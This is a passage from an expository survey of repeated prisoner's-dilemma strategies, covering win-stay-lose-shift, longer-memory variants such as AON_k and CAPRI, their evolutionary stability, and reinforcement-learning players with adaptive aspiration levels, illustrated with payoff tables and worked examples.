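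Other families of rules have the same difficulty. *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014) concludes that larger games inevitably make cooperation harder to evolve, for strategies with any memory length. In *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, Murase and Baek (2021) constructed a strategy that is designed for full cooperation despite errors and never lets the other players do better than its user. It requires a memory of the last 2n − 1 rounds in a group of n, or 3 rounds for a pair and 19 for a group of 10.

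### Waiting longer before cooperating again

*Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017) extends all-or-none to players who remember more than one round. Under its rule AON_k, a player cooperates only if, in each of the last k rounds, all players made the same move. That move can differ between rounds, so mutual cooperation followed by mutual defection qualifies. With two players and k = 1, the rule is WSLS.

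With k = 2, Alice's mistaken defection leads to two rounds of mutual defection instead of one. She gets 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 over the three disrupted rounds instead of 9, so she loses 3 rather than 1. Bob loses 7 rather than 5.

The delay makes deliberate defection less attractive. A player who defects once gains T − R immediately and then loses R − P in each of the k rounds of punishment. In a very long game without errors, defecting once doesn't pay if

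k ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

In the running example, the right-hand side is 1/2, so WSLS is enough. If T is 5.5 instead of 4, a player who defects once under WSLS gets 5.5 + 1 = 6.5 over two rounds, more than the 6 from cooperating. Under AON_2, the same player gets 5.5 + 1 + 1 = 7.5 over three rounds, less than the 9 from cooperating. In games where a cooperator pays c to give the partner b, the condition becomes b/c ≥ (k + 1)/k.

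The price is a lower cooperation rate, because each mistake now causes 2k + 1 defections in all. For two players with a 1% error rate:

| k | Defections caused by one mistake | Long-run cooperation | Smallest b/c, without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (WSLS) | 3 | 97% | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 95% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 11 | 90% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 21 | 81% | 1.1 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first extra round. Errors raise the required ratio slightly. At a 1% error rate, Hilbe and colleagues calculated thresholds of about 2.04 for WSLS and 1.53 for AON_2 when players choose among deterministic strategies that remember two rounds.

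In groups, the losses from size and delay compound, because the probability that everyone intends to cooperate is about (1 − e)^(Nk). At a 1% error rate, ten players using AON_2 cooperate about 81% of the time, as do two players using AON_10.

Hilbe and colleagues also checked all 65,536 deterministic two-round strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. They found eleven that sustain cooperation and leave no player better off switching to another strategy in the set. Four were equivalent to AON_2, four to WSLS, and three were versions of WSLS that punish a round late. When they let strategies evolve, players who remembered two rounds began to cooperate much more once b/c exceeded 1.5, while players who remembered only one reached substantial cooperation only above 2.

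A player can get the two-round delay without remembering two rounds. Boerlijst and colleagues describe "prudent Pavlov", which gives each of its defections one of two private labels to track how far the repair has gone. It recovers from misread moves as well as mistaken ones, but recovery again takes two rounds of mutual defection. An unconditional defector can exploit it in only one round out of three, compared with one out of two for WSLS.

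Researchers have disagreed about how much longer memory helps in general. Hauert and Stenull cite earlier simulations in which it produced no substantially new kinds of strategy. More recently, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, found that it tends to promote cooperation, particularly when players account for the exact sequence of moves. This fits the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, in which players who remembered only how often each side had cooperated, and not when, gained little from a longer memory. That makes sense for a rule like AON_k, since the players have to agree on when to start cooperating again.

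Hauert and Stenull replaced the memory of particular rounds with a running score that each payoff raises or lowers. Their strategy, Adaptor, cooperates while the score stays within a certain range. In games averaging ten rounds, with 1% errors, two Adaptors earned 2.966 a round and two WSLS players earned 2.951. The Adaptors did better because they could repair a mistake without a round of mutual defection. But in games of more than about 500 rounds, the version evolved for short games sometimes became stuck in mutual defection after several errors in quick succession.

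## Who can exploit the rule, and when is it stable?

Noise disrupts cooperation between players who would otherwise sustain it. A partner who never meant to cooperate poses a different problem, because there is no cooperation to restore.

### Unconditional defectors and cooperators

Against an unconditional defector, a WSLS player opens by cooperating and gets 0. It shifts to defection and gets 1, which also counts as a loss, so it shifts back to cooperation and keeps alternating for the rest of the game. The WSLS player averages (S + P)/2 and the defector averages (T + P)/2, or 0.5 and 2.5 in the running example. A tit-for-tat player would get 0 once and then 1 in every later round.

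Even so, a defector gains nothing by exploiting a WSLS player in the running example, since it could have had 3 a round by playing WSLS too. Exploitation makes sense only for an opponent who wants to outscore the WSLS player, or who accepts a lower payoff to do harm.

A WSLS player exploits an unconditional cooperator. Both cooperate until one of them makes a mistake. If the WSLS player defects by accident, it gets 4 and keeps defecting. If the cooperator defects by accident, the WSLS player gets 0, shifts to defection, gets 4 and keeps defecting. The next mistake by either player ends the exploitation, which takes up half of all rounds in the long run. With a 1% error rate, mutual cooperation and exploitation each last about 50 rounds at a time. The WSLS player averages about 3.5 per round and the cooperator about 1.5.

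This harms cooperators, but it protects a population of WSLS players. The table shows why, listing each row strategy's average payoff against each column strategy in a very long game with rare errors.

| | Against WSLS | Against tit-for-tat | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WSLS** | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Always cooperate** | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
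| **Always defect** | 2.5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

In a population of tit-for-tat players, a newcomer who always cooperates gets 3 while the others get 2 from one another, so unconditional cooperators spread. Once they are common, a defector gets 4 from each of them and also spreads. In a population of WSLS players, each gets 3 from the others. Every newcomer in the table gets less than that, and unconditional cooperators get the least, 1.5.

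This defense depends on errors, which reduce cooperation among WSLS players but also reveal which players never retaliate. Without errors, an unconditional cooperator among WSLS players would also get 3 and be indistinguishable from them. Unconditional cooperators could then become more common by chance, which biologists call neutral drift, until there were enough of them to support defectors.

### When following the rule is an equilibrium

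Suppose both players follow WSLS and one considers deviating from it for one round. A standard result for discounted games is that if deviating once never helps in any situation, deviating more than once doesn't help either. A WSLS player can face only four situations, one for each outcome of the last round. For each situation, the table compares the player's next two payoffs with and without the deviation. In both cases, the players cooperate from the third round on.

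| Last round | Next two payoffs from following WSLS | Next two payoffs from deviating once |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | R, R (3, 3) | T, P (4, 1) |
| Both defected | R, R (3, 3) | T, P (4, 1) |
| Only the other defected | P, R (1, 3) | S, P (0, 1) |
| Only the agent defected | P, R (1, 3) | S, P (0, 1) |

When the last moves differed, deviating is worse in both rounds, so it never pays. When they matched, deviating gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round. With a discount factor of δ, following the rule is strictly better if

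δ > (T − R)/(R − P).

In the running example the threshold is 1/2, which corresponds to a game that lasts two rounds on average. Grim trigger needs only δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), or 1/3, because its punishment never ends. If cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, the WSLS threshold is c/(b − c) and the grim trigger threshold is c/b:

| b/c | Smallest δ for WSLS | Smallest δ for grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
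| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 3 (running example) | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

Many studies use the payoffs T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0. With these payoffs, the WSLS threshold is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so WSLS is not an equilibrium in any discounted game. In a game averaging ten rounds, a player who always defects against a WSLS player expects about 31.1 points in total, while one who always cooperates expects 30. The difference per round shrinks as games get longer, but it doesn't approach zero if players make mistakes. In an endless game with 1% errors, the defector averages 2.985 a round against WSLS players, who average 2.951 against each other.

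Waiting longer before cooperating again solves this. Under AON_2, both players defect for two rounds after a mistake, and following this rule is an equilibrium at these payoffs once δ reaches about 0.62.

Sigmund (1998), in *The Social Life of Automata*, analyzes very long games and reaches the matching condition, 2R > T + P. When it holds, WSLS is what he calls a social norm, meaning that deviating from it is a disadvantage even in situations that players reach only by mistake. Otherwise, a player does better by continuing to defect after mutual defection, when WSLS prescribes cooperation.

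Tit-for-tat is not a norm in this sense. If Alice defects by accident, Bob would do better to keep cooperating and get 3 in every later round than to retaliate. Contrite tit-for-tat, like WSLS, is a norm.

### What happens in evolving populations

An equilibrium analysis shows whether players would stay with WSLS, but not how they would come to use it. A lone WSLS player among defectors averages 0.5 per round, while the defectors get 1 from each other. In the running example, WSLS players earn more than defectors only when they are over half of the population.

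Tit-for-tat can make it possible for WSLS to spread in a population of defectors. In a long game, a tit-for-tat player loses almost nothing to defectors and gets 2 against other tit-for-tat players, so even a small group can grow. WSLS players can then spread because they do as well against tit-for-tat players as tit-for-tat players do against each other, and they do better against other WSLS players. Sigmund concludes that WSLS needs a retaliating strategy, such as tit-for-tat or grim trigger, to clear away the defectors first.

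He also describes his 1993 simulations with Nowak. Each strategy consisted of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the last round. They occasionally introduced a small minority with randomly chosen probabilities, and let strategies with higher payoffs become more common. The runs took very different paths depending on which newcomers appeared, but WSLS frequently came to dominate the population.

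Imhof and colleagues studied a simpler competition with more exact mathematics. They modeled a finite population with only the four strategies in the payoff table above, allowing for mutations and mistaken moves. Selection favored unconditional defection when the benefit of cooperation was below a critical value, and WSLS when it was above. Selection never favored tit-for-tat, but including tit-for-tat lowered the benefit that WSLS needed, which fits tit-for-tat's role as a bridge.

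Imhof and colleagues, however, include only four hand-picked strategies. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* sets out the principle that the strategies in such a model should be unbiased and computationally equivalent. The four include WSLS but not grim trigger, which needs exactly the same memory.

Baek and colleagues avoided this problem by including all sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies. Their population had 100 players and a 1% error rate. At each step, one player died at random and another reproduced, and players with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce. Mutations were so rare that at most two strategies were present at a time.

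When cooperating required only a small sacrifice and selection was moderate, the population used WSLS 26.0% of the time and unconditional defection 10.9%. If payoffs had made no difference, it would have used each strategy about 6% of the time. When cooperating required a large sacrifice, the population used unconditional defection 26.6% of the time and WSLS 7.8%. With a small sacrifice and strong selection, it used WSLS close to 100% of the time.

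In very long games, unconditional defectors earn more against WSLS players than WSLS players earn against each other if c/b is above 1/2. Under very weak selection, WSLS was the most common strategy up to a c/b of about 0.46, near that equilibrium threshold. The running example's c/b of 1/3 is well below both values.

In this model, WSLS could sometimes replace defectors without an intermediate strategy. When the cost-to-benefit ratio of cooperation (c/b) was low, a single WSLS player among 99 defectors had a better chance of taking over than the 1 in 100 expected of a strategy with no advantage. WSLS can spread by chance until it is common enough to outperform defection, and this threshold is lower when c/b is lower. At a c/b of 1/5, the threshold is a quarter of the population.

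When players were limited to simpler strategies that responded only to the partner's last move, and only deterministically, the population used unconditional defection 61.9% of the time. Tit-for-tat players displaced defectors, unconditional cooperators displaced tit-for-tat players, and defectors returned. Letting these players randomize helped, because they could then forgive some defections.

Randomizing had mixed effects for memory-one players, and it reduced cooperation when cooperating sacrificed little payoff. In a population that follows WSLS except that players cooperate after mutual defection only with probability x, neither unconditional cooperators nor unconditional defectors can invade if x is low enough. But players with a slightly higher x repair mistakes faster, so they can take over, and each such step makes the population easier for defectors to exploit. Selection is also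 weak against other newcomers that behave almost like WSLS players, and these may be more vulnerable to defectors.

Baek and colleagues also found that a strategy can do well without being stable. At intermediate costs, weak selection favored players who cooperated only after being exploited. Unconditional defectors could have displaced them, but almost none arose because each mutant's four probabilities were drawn at random. A strategy's frequency in a simulation therefore depends on which mutants the model produces as well as on payoffs.

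WSLS also benefits when its competitors are limited to memory-one strategies. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, compared populations limited to these strategies with populations whose players could remember up to three rounds. In a population of eight, with a benefit six times the cost, players cooperated almost always under the memory-one limit but only about 80% of the time when longer memories were allowed. Challengers with longer memories also displaced WSLS more easily. Murase and Baek concluded that WSLS had done so well among memory-one strategies because none of the others could threaten it.

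Stability also depends on whether players move simultaneously or take turns. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that WSLS is evolutionarily stable when players move simultaneously, errors are rare and the benefit of cooperation is large enough. When players take turns and make errors, no cooperative memory-one strategy is evolutionarily stable.

### Learning the rule by watching others

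These models assume that players copy successful strategies exactly. Kim and colleagues instead consider a newcomer who sees only other players' moves. The newcomer watches a population in which everyone uses the same deterministic memory-one strategy, works out which strategies fit what it has seen, and picks the one with the highest expected payoff.

With plenty of observations, the newcomer can find the best response to whatever the population is doing. When errors are rare, only three of the sixteen strategies can be best responses to themselves: unconditional defection for any c/b, grim trigger if c/b is above 1/3, and WSLS if c/b is below 1/2. Of these, only WSLS leads to cooperation. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate unconditionally, and the best response to that is to defect.

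With few observations, the newcomer rarely sees how anyone responds to a mistake. If it sees almost nothing but defection, three strategies fit:

- unconditional defection
- grim trigger
- a reversed version of WSLS, which cooperates only if the last moves differed

If the newcomer considers these equally likely, WSLS is its best choice as long as c/b is below 16/33 (about 0.48). So a population of defectors could switch to cooperation because newcomers don't know what they are joining.

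This escape depends heavily on the reversed strategy. A WSLS player can exploit someone using that strategy in nearly every round, because the WSLS player defects, wins and stays, while the other player sees that their moves differed and cooperates. By Kim and colleagues' general condition, a newcomer in the running example would choose WSLS only if it thought the reversed strategy was more than half as likely as unconditional defection, which is a lot of weight to give such an odd strategy.

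Uncertainty can also undermine cooperation. A newcomer that sees almost nothing but cooperation can't tell WSLS players from players who would tolerate a defection. If it assigns equal probability to the three strategies consistent with what it sees, it will adopt WSLS only if c/b is below 2/9. Otherwise its best choice is to cooperate only after mutual defection.

The running example lies between the two limits, so its population would cycle between strategies. Newcomers would leave WSLS for this less cooperative strategy, later newcomers would respond by defecting unconditionally, and those after them would return to WSLS. With enough observations, the same WSLS population would be stable.

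### Friendly rivals

WSLS sustains cooperation with a copy of itself, but an unconditional defector playing against it earns five times as much as it does. Game theorists call a strategy a partner if it cooperates fully with itself and never lets an opponent average more than R. They call it a rival if it never lets an opponent average more than its own user. WSLS is a partner in the running example, but it isn't a rival because the defector outscores it. Unconditional defection is a rival, but it isn't a partner because it never cooperates with itself.

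Glynatsi and colleagues show that partner strategies exist in every repeated prisoner's dilemma, even among strategies that respond only to the other player's recent moves. In simulations with memories of one to three rounds, evolution strongly favored partners.

Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call a strategy a friendly rival if it meets the first two of the three requirements that Yi and colleagues set for their strategy: recovering from mistakes when playing a copy of itself (efficiency), never being repeatedly exploited (defensibility) and exploiting unconditional cooperators (distinguishability). The first two are enough to make the strategy an equilibrium in very long games with rare errors. Two players can't average more than 2R between them, which is 6 in the running example. If Alice always gets at least half, Bob can't get more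 than 3, and he can get 3 by using the same strategy as Alice. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the temptation, so it works at the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, where WSLS fails. It also holds if Alice announces her strategy in advance.

No memory-one strategy can sustain cooperation, avoid repeated exploitation by a defector, and reliably restore cooperation after a mistake. To sustain cooperation, the player has to cooperate after mutual cooperation. To avoid repeated exploitation, it has to defect both after being exploited and after mutual defection. The only choice left is what to do after exploiting the other player. Cooperating then gives tit-for-tat and defecting gives grim trigger, and neither reliably restores cooperation after a mistake.

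A second round of memory lets a player recognize its own mistakes by comparing what it did with what it should have done. Of the 65,536 deterministic strategies with two rounds of memory, 7,639 are efficient and 2,144 are defensible, but only eight are both. Strategies that are both are called friendly rivals. With three rounds, about 7 trillion of the 18 quintillion strategies are friendly rivals, or roughly four in ten million. About 4.3 trillion of them also exploit unconditional cooperators.

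Murase and Baek picked out one with three rounds of memory that people can follow, and named it CAPRI after its rules:

1. Cooperate while both players are cooperating.
2. Accept punishment after defecting by mistake.
3. Punish a defection from mutual cooperation once, then cooperate if the other player accepts it.
4. Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. In any other case, defect.

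If Alice defects by mistake, Bob defects once while she cooperates, and then both cooperate. Each gets 4 over the two disrupted rounds instead of 6. The pair loses 4 in total, split evenly, compared with 6 under WSLS and 8 under Yi and colleagues' strategy.

### What friendly rivals give up

A friendly rival needs at least twice the memory of WSLS, but the last rule is a bigger drawback. Two CAPRI players can recover from one mistake at a time. If they both defect by accident in the same round, or if either makes another mistake during the repair or soon after it, they usually end up in mutual defection. They then keep defecting until one of them cooperates by accident, which takes about 50 rounds at a 1% error rate. WSLS players would start cooperating again on their own, but a defector could exploit that.

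Following CAPRI's moves through each combination of two errors gives a defection rate of about 8.5 times the error rate when errors are rare, compared with 3 times for WSLS. With 1% errors, two CAPRI players cooperate about 92% of the time and two WSLS players 97%. CAPRI is slightly better at repairing single mistakes but cooperates less overall at this error rate.

CAPRI is also unforgiving toward partners who repair mistakes differently. Suppose Alice plays CAPRI and Bob plays WSLS. They cooperate until either makes a mistake. Bob then responds in a way that Alice's first four rules don't cover, so she defects every round from then on, while he alternates between cooperating and defecting. A single further mistake doesn't restore cooperation. Alice averages 2.5 and Bob 0.5, the same as if she were an unconditional defector. She never falls behind, but both would be better off if she had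 played WSLS.

The guarantees also concern long-run averages. Yi and colleagues point out that their results assume rare errors and games that last much longer than the typical time between errors. At a 1% error rate, games would need to last many hundreds of rounds.

Early evolutionary tests were very favorable, but neither was a fair comparison with WSLS. Yi and colleagues tested their strategy against all sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, and it took over from 99.3% of 4,854 starting points. However, they set the cost of cooperation at exactly half the benefit, the point at which WSLS stops being stable. Murase and Baek used a default benefit of three times the cost, and CAPRI was the most common strategy under almost all the conditions they tested. But apart from the friendly rivals, the competing strategies could respond only to the partner's last move, so WSLS was not among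 them.

In later simulations, Murase and Baek let players use any deterministic strategy with up to three rounds of memory. When everyone in the population played everyone else, friendly rivals appeared in only about one case in a thousand. No challenger had an advantage over friendly rivals, but other cooperative strategies, which are far more numerous, did equally well against them and could replace them by chance.

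In a population divided into 1,000 pairs, friendly rivals became the most common type as long as new strategies appeared often enough. Players played only within their pair but sometimes copied successful players from other pairs. With memory-one strategies, WSLS kept spreading from pair to pair because its users earned more together, but kept losing within pairs because a defector always beat its WSLS partner. Friendly rivals spread between pairs without losing within them. Cooperation reached nearly 100%, even with benefits too low to support cooperation in a mixed population.

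Finding a friendly rival strategy by chance is hard. Murase and Baek's simulations deliberately introduced many strategies with short memories, but friendly rivals were still rare among them. They expect the proportion to fall further with longer memories, making discovery by random mutation practically impossible. A designer who wanted an agent to use such a strategy would probably have to program it in.

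## What happens when the aspiration level adapts?

Someone has to choose a WSLS player's aspiration level, and a good choice depends on the payoffs. In the running example, a level of 2 works well. If the payoffs are ten times as large, mutual defection is worth 10 and counts as a win at that level, so an agent that starts defecting never returns to cooperation. An agent that doesn't know the payoffs in advance could instead learn its aspiration level from experience.

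Researchers have let experience change how likely an agent is to cooperate and what payoff it counts as good enough (its aspiration level).

### Learning in small steps

A WSLS player switches moves after one loss, but an agent using the Bush-Mosteller rule only becomes more or less likely to repeat its move. The rule goes back to a 1955 learning model by Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller. In 2002, Michael Macy and Andreas Flache studied a version of it in social dilemmas. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts replicated and extended their work in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2008).

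After each round, the agent calculates a stimulus s from its payoff and its aspiration level A:

s = (payoff − A) / (largest possible distance between a payoff and A).

The stimulus always lies between −1 and 1. Let q be the probability with which the agent chose the action it just took, and l a learning rate between 0 and 1. The new probability of that action is

q + (1 − q)ls if s is zero or positive, and q + qls if s is negative.

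Suppose A is 2, l is 0.5 and the agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The largest distance between a payoff and A is 2. Mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 3, so s is 1/2 and the probability of cooperating rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. Mutual defection gives a payoff of 1, so s is −1/2 and the probability of defecting falls to 0.375, which also raises the probability of cooperating to 0.625.

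The table shows the agent's new probability of cooperating after each outcome, for three aspiration levels.

| Aspiration level | Both cooperated | Both defected | Only the other defected | Only the agent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.679 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3.5 | 0.464 | 0.679 | 0.250 | 0.464 |

The middle row is a softened version of WSLS. With an aspiration level of 0.5, mutual defection makes further defection more likely. With a level of 3.5, mutual cooperation makes further cooperation less likely, and no outcome satisfies both players.

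The long-run outcome has been proved for learners with fixed aspirations who make no mistakes. Izquierdo and colleagues report that two such learners converge to mutual cooperation with probability 1 if their aspiration levels are between P and R. If the levels are above R, they never settle. If the levels are between S and P, they can settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In simulations with an aspiration level of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.5 and an initial 90% chance of cooperating, about 70% of pairs settled on cooperation and about 30% on defection.

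Players can lock into cooperation even when their probability of cooperating falls on average. With A = 2 and l = 0.5, suppose both have a 90% chance of cooperating. In 82% of cases they make the same move, and the probability rises to 92.5%. In the other 18%, one exploits the other, and the probability drops to 45% for both. The average after one round is about 84%. But each round of mutual cooperation makes the next defection less likely, so a run of cooperation can last forever. Izquierdo and colleagues put the chance that a permanent run starts immediately at about 44%. If it doesn't, the players get more chances later.

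Slow learners need a much longer run of luck. At a learning rate of 1/16, the 44% becomes about 0.14%. Slow learners also spend most of their time far from a 90% chance of cooperating, because the average upward and downward changes cancel out at 1/(1 + √3), or about 37%. In simulations by Izquierdo and colleagues, players with a learning rate of 0.5 were almost certain to be cooperating after 512 rounds. With a learning rate of 1/16, their chance of cooperating was still around 37% after more than two million rounds. The proof covers both learning rates, but it is of little practical use for the lower one.

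Mistakes remove the guarantee. Suppose two Bush-Mosteller learners, Alice and Bob, have cooperated for a long time and Alice defects by accident. With a learning rate of 0.5, each player's probability of cooperating falls from nearly 1 to about 0.5. Two WSLS players would both defect in the next round and then both cooperate. Alice and Bob both defect in the next round only about a quarter of the time, and half the time one exploits the other. With mistakes in 0.1% of moves, simulated pairs with this learning rate kept losing cooperation and regaining it. At a learning rate of 0.25, they usually took much longer to regain it.

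With the aspiration level at 0.5, the simulations suggest that even very rare mistakes eventually lead to mutual defection. One accidental defection is enough to disrupt cooperation, but when a player cooperates by accident during mutual defection, both players learn to defect more.

### Letting the aspiration level follow the payoffs

The usual way to make the aspiration level adapt is to move it part of the way toward the latest payoff:

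A′ = (1 − h)A + h × payoff.

The parameter h sets how fast the aspiration level moves toward the payoffs the agent receives. At h = 0 the aspiration level is fixed, and at h = 1 it equals the previous payoff. With h = 0.1, an agent that starts at 2 and receives 3 every round has an aspiration level of about 2.88 after twenty rounds.

An agent can also get used to mutual defection. Its aspiration level then approaches 1, and it has no reason to change. However, a single mistake can get two players out of mutual defection. In the table, both players switch moves after any loss, h is 0.1, and both are used to mutual defection when Alice cooperates by accident.

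| Round | Alice | Bob | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Aspirations before the round (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates by mistake | Defects | 0, 4 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 0.90, 1.30 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 4, 0 | 0.91, 1.27 |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 1.22, 1.14 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | 1.20, 1.13 |

Bob's windfall in round 1 raises his aspiration level, so mutual defection no longer satisfies him. He tries cooperating, which gives Alice a windfall too. By round 4 both have aspiration levels above 1, which makes them WSLS players, and they start cooperating together. If their aspiration levels had been fixed at 0.9, they would have gone straight back to mutual defection.

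This only works if the players adapt slowly enough. Tanabe and Masuda (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, derive the condition

(P − S)/(T − P) < (1 − h)².

In the running example, h has to be below about 0.42, and with the simulation payoffs (T=5, R=4, P=2, S=0) it has to be below about 0.18. Otherwise, the zero that Bob gets in round 3 pulls his aspiration level back below the payoff for mutual defection.

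A mistake during cooperation does less damage. Suppose both players are used to getting 3, h is again 0.1, and Alice defects by accident. Her aspiration level rises to 3.1 and Bob's falls to 2.7. Both still count mutual defection as a loss, so the usual WSLS repair follows. So a single mistake can move the players from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but not the other way.

That repair fails if the players adapt too fast. If h is 2/3 or more, Bob's aspiration level falls so far after he is exploited that the 1 he gets for mutual defection satisfies him. Posch and colleagues analyzed the extreme case, h = 1, in which a player repeats its move if it did at least as well as in the round before. Masuda and Nakamura (2018) report in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* that this analysis showed mutual cooperation is difficult under the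 rule. In the running example, Alice's mistake starts a four-round cycle in which she exploits Bob, both defect, he exploits her, and both defect again. Each averages 1.5 a round, half of what they earned before the mistake.

Posch and colleagues also found that players who adapt extremely slowly establish mutual cooperation, provided the temptation payoff T isn't too large. If T is 5.5, for example, one mistaken defection by Alice can start a cycle that prevents stable cooperation. She gets 5.5 in that round and 1 in the next, an average of 3.25, so her aspiration level ends up slightly above 3. When both players return to cooperation, she counts 3 as a loss and defects again, and the three rounds repeat. Alice averages about 3.17, which keeps her aspiration level too high for cooperation to satisfy her, while Bob averages 1.33. The cycle is possible because T + P is greater than 2R, the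 same condition that makes ordinary WSLS vulnerable to deliberate defection.

Fluctuating payoffs are another problem, because an adapting aspiration level closes the gap between itself and R, and that gap keeps a cooperating player from treating small dips in payoff as losses. Once the level is close to 3, nearly half of the rounds of mutual cooperation look like losses, however small the fluctuations are. A player that switches after every loss would rarely cooperate for long. A graded rule like Bush-Mosteller works better, because a payoff only slightly below the aspiration level hardly changes what the player does.

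### The 1998 convergence theorem

The strongest mathematical result in favor of moving aspirations comes from Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*. They considered two players who repeatedly play a game with two moves each, such as the prisoner's dilemma, under these assumptions:

- A player switches moves only if its payoff is below its aspiration level, with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall.
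- Each player's aspiration level moves toward the payoffs it receives.
- Occasionally, a random shock changes a player's aspiration level.

Karandikar and colleagues proved that if aspirations move slowly enough and shocks are rare enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time. Like WSLS players, they need to know only their own moves and payoffs.

Slow updating gives players time to return to cooperation before their aspiration levels fall much. Suppose that a dissatisfied player switches half the time and that both aspiration levels lie between 1 and 3. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players, and reaching it from mutual defection takes eight rounds on average. If h is 0.001, a player used to getting 3 lowers its aspiration level by at most 0.024 in eight rounds. If h is 0.3, the player could be content with mutual defection by then.

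Without the shocks, two players with aspiration levels of exactly 1 would defect forever. Suppose a shock raises Alice's level to 1.5. She is now dissatisfied with mutual defection and at some point cooperates. She gets 0, but Bob gets 4, which raises his aspiration level a little above 1. When she goes back to defecting, both are dissatisfied, and they may eventually both switch to cooperation in the same round. After that, their aspiration levels climb toward 3.

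A shock during mutual cooperation has no such lasting effect. If Alice's aspiration level jumps above 3, she defects and Bob soon retaliates. Mutual defection leaves both dissatisfied, so they keep trying other moves until her level drifts back down and cooperation satisfies her again.

Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, adaptive learning and cooperation in repeated games*, had earlier described much the same feedback. They point out that the players look like sophisticated players who deliberately punish defection, although each is only reacting to its own payoffs. In their model, aspiration levels stay fixed during play but have to match the average payoffs the players end up with. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation always meets this requirement, and other outcomes can too, depending on the payoffs.

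The 1998 theorem describes only what happens eventually, which in practice can take a long time if shocks are rare. If each player has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shock in every round, two players stuck in mutual defection wait an average of 500 rounds for the first shock, and it may not push them toward cooperation.

The theorem also doesn't apply to Macy and Flache's version of the Bush-Mosteller rule. Izquierdo and colleagues explain that this line of theory assumes inertia, meaning that players tend to repeat their most recent action. Macy and Flache's players instead cooperate with some probability, so they may defect right after a successful round of cooperation.

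Models with inertia don't always lead to cooperation. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, studied players who keep their aspirations fixed through many plays of a game, then adjust them before the next series. The steady states include both efficient outcomes and "protected" equilibria, in which neither player is hurt if the other deviates. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is protected because a player only gains if the other starts cooperating. The players' initial aspirations can affect which steady state they reach. In this model, random disturbances affect the players' tendencies to choose each action, whereas in the 1998 model they affect the aspirations. The conclusion that players must end up cooperating therefore depends on where the disturbances occur, which would be hard to check in a real agent.

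Cooperation also depends on the players staying together. Bendor and colleagues argued in 1994 that it wouldn't survive among players who meet a new partner each time, because the victim retaliates against somebody else and the defector keeps its gain. Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999) modeled such a population with one aspiration level shared by everybody and updated from a statistic like the average payoff. They found that cooperation can persist, but only partially.

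### How fast can players adapt?

The proofs leave a gap between players that adapt extremely slowly and players that compare each payoff only with the last one. The evidence in between comes from simulations. Masuda and Nakamura combined a moving aspiration level with a modified Bush-Mosteller rule, in which the stimulus is

s = tanh(β(payoff − A)).

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, and β determines how steeply. At β = 3, a payoff one point above the aspiration level gives a stimulus of 0.995. If that payoff came from mutual cooperation, an agent's probability of cooperating would rise from 50% to 99.75%, compared with 62.5% in the earlier example. If β is infinite and the aspiration level is fixed between P and R, the rule is WSLS.

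Masuda and Nakamura used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two learners cooperated in most rounds if h was small and β was above about 2.7. A hundred rounds were enough to reach this level of cooperation, and the result held up fairly well when players made the wrong move 10% of the time. With Macy and Flache's stimulus, which can't produce such strong reactions, the learners cooperated much less at any h.

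This fits the earlier example of Alice's accidental defection, in which weak reactions made each player unpredictable to the other. Strong reactions to single payoffs help two learners coordinate, though they would be a poor way to learn about a fixed environment.

In games where cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, the b/c needed for near-complete cooperation hardly changed as the aspiration level's adaptation speed, h, rose to about 0.25. But adaptation could be too slow. In games of 1,000 rounds, players could overcome a badly chosen initial aspiration level only if h was above about 0.03. The 1998 theorem avoids this problem only because it allows unlimited time.

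Adapting also protects the agent from a defector, which WSLS doesn't do. The table compares the adaptive agent's average payoffs at h = 0.3, β = 3 and a 2% error rate with those of WSLS in very long games with rare errors. Both use the same payoff matrix.

| Opponent | Masuda and Nakamura's learner | WSLS |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | About 1 | 0.5 |
| Always cooperate | More than 4.5 | 4 |
| Tit-for-tat | About 2.5 | 2.25 |

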